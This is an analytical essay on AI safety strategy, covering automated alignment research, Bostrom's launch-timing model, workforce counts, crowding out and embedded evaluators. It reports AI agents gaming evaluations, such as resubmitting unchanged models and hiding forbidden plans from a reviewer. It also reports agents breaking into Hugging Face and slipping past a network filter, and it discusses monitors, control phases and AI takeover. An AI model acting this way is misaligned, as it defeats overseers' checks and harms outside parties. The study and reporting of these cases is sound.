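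This much AI labour helps less than its size suggests, because returns diminish. Suppose making advanced AI safe could take anywhere from 100 to 100 million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. The human work alone then gives a 33% chance of success, and the AI labour raises this to 67%. Doubling the AI labour would add only another five percentage points.

The researcher also has to allow for the chance that AI labour arrives too late or isn't good enough to use. Ordinary research is valuable mostly in that case, and preparation then achieves nothing. Suppose the 1% improvement takes 100 person-years of preparation. If automation works, each person-year adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years, or about 1/10,000 of the total. If it fails, a year of ordinary research adds 1/10,000 to the human total. The two options are therefore about equally good if she gives usable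 AI labour a 50% chance. If the same improvement takes only ten person-years, preparation is better at any chance above 9%.

People can prepare for AI systems to do safety research by turning a vague worry, such as "the model might deceive us", into a problem with a clear test of success, so that an AI system can start on it without asking what counts as a solution. They can also build ways to check results, and collect records of past failures and of experiments that didn't work. And they can look for grounds to trust the systems, for example by testing whether a monitor catches an AI that has been told to sabotage its own research. Nearsightedness affects preparation too, because some of it goes out of date quickly. For example, a benchmark that today's models fail may be too easy to tell next year's models apart.

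### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most direct test so far, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

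Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks per fault. On each benchmark, they measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a single benchmark without improvement gave the method a score of zero. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

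The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The improvement remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. It also appeared in almost every case when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations with the trained models.

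Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison isn't direct. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If every method were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four human ideas about one. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the margin on those faults means little. Chen and colleagues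 acknowledge the first two problems, and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

Running more agents is cheap, though. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

The experiment also gives some evidence on which preparation helps. Across 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't carry over to other tests. On flattery, removing the survey of earlier research cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and stopping the agents from reading each other's results cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each of these drops comes from a single run, so their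 sizes are uncertain. Still, people seem to have contributed more by deciding what to measure and organising the work than by suggesting methods, at least for faults that already have a large literature.

In a further trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is less impressive because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Two of the three researchers named above were also affiliated with Anthropic, which made both models.

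Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model for tables was built to handle. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

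They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses much like the human researchers'. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

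Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the model and the software around it probably weren't the main cause. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

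In the two experiments, the same model could improve a score that people had carefully designed, but it couldn't judge whether it had answered an open question. If later systems have the same weakness, giving them well-posed problems and good tests could increase the effectiveness of their labour by far more than 1%.

AI companies report faster progress, but the figures are their own and concern AI research in general. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI claimed to have reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI had said in July that GPT-5.6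 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page technical documentation.

### Objections to waiting for AI labour

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought that automating this research had a real chance of working and could matter enormously. He also thought it could fail if people can't check the results, if the systems aren't trustworthy, or if there is too little time to use them.

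Experiments that others can repeat are the easiest research to check, and conceptual work, such as an argument that a training method will still be safe on a much more capable model, is the hardest. Carlsmith suggested automating the experimental work first and using it to make the rest safer to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this may not be enough, because even if no AI system sabotages the research, the results may look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe, whereas if they knew the research had failed, they could stop.

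Suppose safety research done by AI systems has a 60% chance of making the next system safe, a 20% chance of failing visibly and a 20% chance of failing unnoticed. If a visible failure leads to a delay that ends well half the time, and an unnoticed failure always ends in catastrophe, the overall chance of success is 70%. A better check that catches half of the otherwise unnoticed failures raises this to 75%. Doubling the AI labour in the earlier example would produce the same gain.

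Trust is a separate problem, because an AI system that wants to mislead its developers can choose where to put its errors. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the final judge of cheating was the same model that did the research, so it may have missed tricks that it would have come up with itself. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

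The useful period may be short because AI systems that can do safety research can probably also make AI more capable. If it lasts three months instead of a year, the 1,000,000 researcher-years in the example shrink to 250,000, and the chance of success falls from 67% to 57%. Adding more AI systems can't eliminate the wait between steps when each step depends on the last, and there must be enough computing power to run them.

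Slow experiments would make this worse. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each took half an hour of training. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. Meanwhile, capabilities research could get further ahead, because its improvements are often quicker to measure.

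These objections count against leaving all safety research until AI systems can do it, but they mostly strengthen the case for preparation. A 1% improvement in the AI labour adds almost as much to the chance of success in a three-month period as in a year-long one, because it increases the total by nearly the same proportion. And tests that take years to develop would be useless if people started on them only when the period began.

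### How long to wait before launching

Developers could also lengthen the period by holding back a system they are able to build. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how long they should wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people already alive. Without superintelligence they will all die eventually, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

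Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medical advances keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk of *x*, launching now rather than never lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the expected medical advances. If superintelligence extends the average to only 60 years, the risk has to be below 33%.

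If developers can wait, safety research lowers the risk, but people continue to die before they can benefit. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. Expected life is longest if they launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *k* is 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during the year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

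The table shows how long to wait. The waiting times are those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds follow from the formula.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
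| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. For someone who puts the initial risk at 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if the risk falls by 10% a year, but to wait about a year and a half if it falls by 50%.

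A steady rate of progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom also divides the time into phases. Before anyone can build the system, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 5% a year until the system exists, at 70% a year for the next 3.6 months and at 25% a year for the following year. Then the easier problems run out and the rate drops back to 5%. The 3.6 months of fastest progress cut the risk by about 30%, as much as seven years of research at the earlier rate.

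With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 9.4 months after the system becomes available. If developers could also skip the five years before that point, doing so would be best in the model unless the initial risk was very high. At 20%, they would then pause for 1.3 years, until the slower phase begins, because they would have done less safety work beforehand. For many such settings, Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

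For the researcher, this makes the months just before launch the most valuable time for safety work, and makes it important to prepare for them. But the argument depends on the size of the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumed. Chen and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that capable systems speed up safety work whose results can be measured well, but it can't show that they will lower the risk of catastrophe by 30% in under four months.

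Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause later. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance more suddenly when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months.

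### What the person-affecting view leaves out

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought its premise decided the answer. One objected that the same reasoning would have had earlier generations gamble everything on a small chance of immortality. The best wait does depend heavily on the premise. Suppose the aim is instead to give humanity the best chance of a long future, and the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk that some other disaster destroys it. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months under the paper's premise.

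Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but that it is worth working out as one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and care relatively little about people in other countries today. Most budgets fit that description, but his critics could answer that few politicians would find human extinction acceptable merely because everyone alive had lived well.

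Other objections apply even if only existing people count. Jan Kulveit objected that the model measures the length and quality of their lives but leaves out most of what they want, such as the survival of their children or of the world. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, added that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Very few people would agree to a plan that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, but it would be acceptable under the simplest version of the model, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

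The model also treats immediate death as the worst outcome. One reader thought it more likely that a few people would control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps forever. If such an outcome is much worse than death, even a small chance of it could justify a long wait. Another reader asked why the main analysis gave no probability to medical advances without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in extending life would make it reasonable to wait longer, but noted that this progress had been slow.

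Bostrom's conclusion about when to pause is more robust than his conclusion about how long to pause. Someone who cares about future generations would wait much longer before launching, but would also want as much of the delay as possible to fall when research lowers the risk fastest. She would be less willing to hurry through the earlier years, because each of them also lowers the risk a little, and a year's delay is a much smaller loss by her values than by Bostrom's.

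### The pauses of 2026

Häggström worried that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would read Bostrom's paper as encouragement to press ahead. Amodei has since asked for "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

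The pauses companies have actually made were much shorter and followed security failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

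OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

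Little is publicly known about the safety work done in these weeks. OpenAI's condition for resuming suggests that much of it concerned keeping agents contained. Containment is worth working on, but it may not make the next model better aligned. If the September ban on tool use covered research agents, it prevented the company's best models from doing safety research during the pause.

Bostrom's scenario gives a rough idea of what Amodei's extra time could achieve. If the risk starts at 10%, one extra year after developers have a system they could launch lowers it to 5.7%, and a second year lowers it only to 5.0%. Before that point, the risk falls by a twentieth each year, so one extra year lowers it to 9.5% and two years lower it to 9.0%. The effect of extra time in 2026 may lie somewhere in between, since AI systems already do some of the research but developers can't yet study the system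 that will matter most.

A company with a lead of only a few months can't pause for a year on its own, which is a good reason for Amodei to ask for coordination. But a four-month lead would cover the 3.6 months of fastest progress and lower the risk from 10% to 7%, if the company had its tests and research agents ready when the pause began.

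## Research capacity: people, compute and access to models

A company that pauses for four months can use the time well only if the people who will run the tests are already trained. Funders can rent computer chips within days, but they can't produce an experienced researcher that quickly or make a company give outsiders access to its unreleased models.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time in the field, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 and 100 respectively. The technical researchers work at 67 active organisations, more than half of which have five people or fewer. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50, Anthropic 40 and METR 31.

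The author made an intuitive guess at each organisation's headcount after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses for the AI companies may be too low because they leave out staff who work on safety only some of the time. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the count. Another noticed that each new version also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true present total might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The policy figure may be too high because it includes institutes with broad interests. The author counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerns the risks of transformative AI.

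The author's fitted curves show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Technical staff have probably grown faster than that, because the author assigns every organisation its present size from the day it was founded, and so counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year. If safety researchers grew by 21% a year and capabilities researchers by 35%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by about two fifths in five years.

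If the technical field kept growing at 21%, it had about 730 people in 2026. Journalists give much lower figures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety while more than 20,000 work on AGI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used a rough estimate of company staffing to suggest that the safety workforce might fit on one transatlantic flight. These lower figures probably reflect a narrower definition of safety work. If that definition is the relevant one, the field is several times as neglected as the estimate of 730 suggests.

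### What runs short first

Philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025 was about $500,000 for each person counted in the workforce that year. The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 would be $1.3 million each if the workforce grew by a quarter. Some of these people work for companies or governments, so the sum available for each of the others is larger. If funding triples while the workforce grows by a quarter, a shortage of people probably limits the field more than a shortage of money. Some organisations can still be short of funds, especially in policy advocacy, which attracts less money than technical research.

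The table shows roughly how long it takes to expand each input. The time for access to models comes from the agreements of autumn 2026, and the rest are guesses.

| Input | Time to add more | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for small experiments | Days | Money |
| Access to a company's internal models | One to three months | The company's consent |
| A new organisation | Six months to two years | People able to lead it |
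| A productive researcher | About two years | Mentors' time |
| A mentor | Five years or more | Research experience |

Some kinds of research need little compute. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers, each trial used one chip for about half an hour. But few outsiders could afford to repeat a leading model's training run, so anyone who wants to study such a run needs the company's records and intermediate versions of the model.

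The number of mentors limits how fast the field can grow. With 600 technical researchers, growth of 21% a year adds 126 people. If each mentor takes two trainees and 80% of trainees stay, that requires 79 mentors. Doubling the field in one year would require 375 mentors, more than 60% of current researchers. Many organisations have five people or fewer, and few of these could spare a mentor. Training programmes already turn away promising applicants, which also suggests that places are scarcer than candidates.

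MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded their own safety organisations. This is a good placement rate, but MATS selects people who already want to enter the field, so some would have entered without it. MATS does claim in its 2024 report that the programme significantly changed what participants went on to do. There is little information on how many participants in other technical fellowships build careers in the field.

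If the deadline is near, experienced researchers will run short first. Anthropic and OpenAI both now want outside evaluators, and the same few groups supply them. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, about a fifth of its 2025 staff, and is also preparing work at OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is sending six to OpenAI, nearly a third of the 19 it had in 2025. Both groups may have grown since, but any researcher they hire from another safety organisation leaves that organisation with one fewer.

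### When training others beats doing research

Suppose a researcher spends one year training two people, who become fully productive at the start of year three. By year *T* she has done T − 1 years of research herself and they have done 2(T − 2), which makes 3T − 5 in total. If she had worked alone, she would have done *T*. Training therefore pays if

3T − 5 > T, or T > 2.5

If AI arrives after two years, she has lost a researcher-year and gained nothing. If it arrives after five, she and her trainees have done ten researcher-years of work instead of the five she would have done alone.

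More generally, let *m* be the number of fully productive researchers that the training adds, and *d* the number of years before they start. Training pays if

T > d + 1/m

People who leave the field and people who would have joined anyway both reduce *m*. Weak mentoring can reduce *m* and lengthen *d*. The table adds these problems one at a time, using MATS's figure of 80% for the share who stay and invented figures for the others.

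| Assumption added | m | d | Pays if the deadline is more than | Gain after 4 years | Gain after 12 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2.5 years away | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| A fifth leave the field | 1.6 | 2 | 2.6 years | 2.2 | 15.0 |
| Half of the rest would have joined anyway | 0.8 | 2 | 3.3 years | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Trainees are half as productive | 0.4 | 2 | 4.5 years | −0.2 | 3.0 |
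| They need a further year to become productive | 0.4 | 3 | 5.5 years | −0.6 | 2.6 |

The gains are in researcher-years, compared with working alone. Four years from December 2026 is roughly the Metaculus median for AGI, and twelve is roughly Ord's for transformative AI. With twelve years, training produces a gain in every row. With four, it still produces a gain if some trainees leave and others would have joined anyway, but not if the remaining trainees are also only half as productive. If the researcher accepts Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder and thinks human research will matter little after that, she shouldn't train anyone.

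Losing a fifth of the trainees to dropout delays the break-even date by only about six weeks, while poor mentoring delays it by years. A mentor with a short deadline should therefore worry more about how soon her trainees can work without her than about whether they will stay. Someone who has already trained neural networks for a living may need only a few months to work independently, so the most useful trainees on short timelines are probably experienced engineers from other fields.

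The gain can also be permanently limited if she trains people who would have joined the field anyway. Suppose both trainees would have entered a year later without her. Her training adds a year of work from each. After subtracting her own lost year, the net gain is one researcher-year, however long AI takes to arrive. If one trainee drops out, there is no net gain.

Suppose, as in the earlier recruiting example, that she assigns a 20% chance to three years, 60% to twelve and 20% to twenty-five. Under the bottom row's assumptions, training loses one researcher-year at three years but gains 2.9 on average. If an extra year of work loses value in proportion to the field's growth, at 21% a year, the loss at three years cancels about two thirds of the later gains. The average gain from training is then still positive, but a small error in any input could make it negative.

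### Whether companies would have done the work anyway

All of these calculations assume that an extra researcher-year adds a full year to the total. It may add less, according to an argument from September 2026 that safety effort tends towards an equilibrium, so outsiders who add to it may only cause companies or governments to do less. Economists call this crowding out. The argument involves two equilibria, one commercial and one that depends on how aware people are of the risk.

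The commercial one starts from the fact that safety work can be profitable. It protects a company's brand and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. The company funds it until another dollar of safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. Suppose it spends *x* million dollars a year on some kind of safety work, outsiders supply *y* million dollars' worth of the same work, and the company's benefit is b × ln(x + y). If a dollar spent elsewhere returns *r* dollars, the company stops when

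b / (x + y) = r, or x + y = b/r

With *b* at 1,000 and *r* at 2, the total is always $500 million. If philanthropists pay for $50 million of it, the company spends $450 million and has $50 million more for other things, probably including faster AI development. But if lawsuits or customers raise the commercial value of safety by 10%, *b* becomes 1,100 and the total rises to $550 million.

By this reasoning, someone who trains models to refuse harmful requests adds little, whether she works inside the company or outside it, because the company would have paid for most of that work anyway. Someone who changes how much the company loses when its models misbehave can achieve much more. Research that helps only against an AI takeover should also avoid crowding out companies' own work, because it has little commercial value and they would do little of it themselves.

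The result assumes that outside work is a perfect substitute for the company's own. If the company cuts its own spending by only 60 cents for each dollar of outside work, total spending rises by 40 cents. A company that spends nothing on the problem has nothing to cut, so a published method may help most at the least careful companies. If experienced researchers are scarcer than money, the company can't easily replace one who works elsewhere. The argument includes a concession that people who care about existential risk may do the work better, and may keep a company from hiding a problem instead of fixing it.

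Slow responses also weaken this effect. A company that sets its research budget once a year will not respond immediately to a new method from outside. If it takes a year to respond and AI arrives in two years, the outside work adds to the total for the first of those years.

The second equilibrium works like a thermostat. Visible failures make people more aware of the risk, so companies and governments put more effort into safety. That reduces the failures, and people become less concerned and relax their efforts. Outside work that prevents visible failures therefore replaces some of the effort those failures would have provoked. A simple model shows how much. If one unit of safety effort prevents *g* warning signs, and each warning sign would have led others to add *h* units of effort, one extra unit from outside raises the total by

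1 / (1 + gh)

Half of the outside effort remains if *gh* is 1, and a fifth remains if it is 4. Outside work would be nearly useless only if people reacted very strongly to warnings, and their reaction would then provide a lot of protection without help from philanthropists.

Events in 2026 fit the idea that failures raise safety effort. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such lawsuits make unsafe models more expensive, which raises *b*. These events don't show the other half of the mechanism, that companies cut their own safety work when outsiders do more, and nobody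 appears to have measured that effect.

A thermostat that responds to failures people can see can also settle at the wrong temperature, because a model that hides its aims until it is powerful would cause no alarm. The argument includes this limitation, and its equilibrium lasts only until AI systems can take over. It divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems couldn't take over even without controls. In the second, only controls stop them. In the third, controls no longer work and the systems have to be aligned.

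In the first phase, good controls may therefore do harm if they prevent a frightening but contained incident that could have persuaded governments to sign a treaty. Researchers might develop control methods but keep them secret until the second phase. This is hard to accept in practice because nobody knows when that phase begins, people need practice to make controls work, and every incident has victims. Suppose that withholding controls makes a useful warning 20 percentage points more likely, and that the warning would lower later risk by one point. The expected gain is 0.2 points. But if there is a 1% chance that the second phase has already begun, and a lack of controls would then raise the risk of takeover by 30 points, the expected loss is 0.3 points.

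The more practical advice is to fund policy advocacy, ways to verify a treaty, and ambitious alignment methods that companies have no commercial reason to develop. Advocacy might also be crowded out, since technology companies can respond by lobbying more. One reply is that this would at least cost them money, and that lobbying has diminishing returns too. Another is that groups with a plan ready could be very influential after a serious incident.

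Independent evaluation avoids both kinds of crowding out fairly well. An evaluator who finds a hidden fault reveals a warning sign before anyone is harmed. A company can't simply replace a philanthropist's money with its own, because an evaluator who depends on the company for income is no longer independent.

### What outside researchers can examine

For several years, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes such tests from GPT-4 onwards, and for GPT-5 they covered deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.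 The companies decided which of the non-public information METR could publish.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model aren't enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so no test of a final version could have prevented it.

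In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

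Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and look for ways to misuse them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide reports that the two already ran a joint business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

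OpenAI took two months to reach its first agreements, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Six people from Apollo will stay for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December.

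| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, broadly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
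| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. She added that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk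 to employees, who can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in, but he judged that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. A dispute in the autumn makes the limits on conversation more worrying. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees may now hesitate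 before telling an evaluator something useful.

How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment from it. This protects Transluce's independence but means donors have to pay the salaries. If a company pays the whole cost, as Anthropic does for Accenture's work, the evaluator has a reason to avoid findings that could end the contract.

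Much safety research needs none of this access. Academics can train and study the internals of models whose weights are public, test released commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, and work on theory or policy. But none of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is a university group. Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can't find out when in training a fault appeared, whether the training data rewarded it, how often it occurs when employees use the model, or whether the company's monitors would have caught it. For example, a university group that shows deception emerging in a small open model can't tell whether the same thing happened in OpenAI's largest training run.

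The embedded teams can examine some of these questions, but they are very small. METR's six people at Anthropic are about 1% of the technical field. Apollo's six will do two researcher-years of work at OpenAI in four months. If they started when OpenAI announced the agreement, they will finish in March 2027, and Apollo will still have to negotiate redactions before it publishes all its findings. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in mid-2028 would then have little more than a year to act on the findings.

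## Whether decision-makers have safety tools in time

Suppose Apollo's team finds that an OpenAI model hides sabotage from the company's monitors. The finding lowers the risk only if someone then fixes the model or delays it. Similarly, a monitor, a forecast or an alignment method can prevent a catastrophe only if decision-makers have it, trust it and are allowed to act on it.

### From a tool to a decision

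At least four things have to go right for a safety tool to affect a decision. The tool has to exist and work, and the company or government that needs it has to have it. Its staff have to understand the tool and trust it enough to use it, and someone has to have the authority to act on what they find. The tool's expected benefit is its full potential multiplied by the chance of each step succeeding once the earlier ones have. With invented chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, that is a tenth of its potential.

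| Change | Calculation | Share of the tool's potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Make the tool perfect | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Raise one of the weaker steps to 0.75 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 15% |
| Raise all three weaker steps to 0.75 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 | 34% |

Getting the imperfect tool to half of the institutions that lack it increases what it achieves by 50%, compared with 25% for making the tool perfect.

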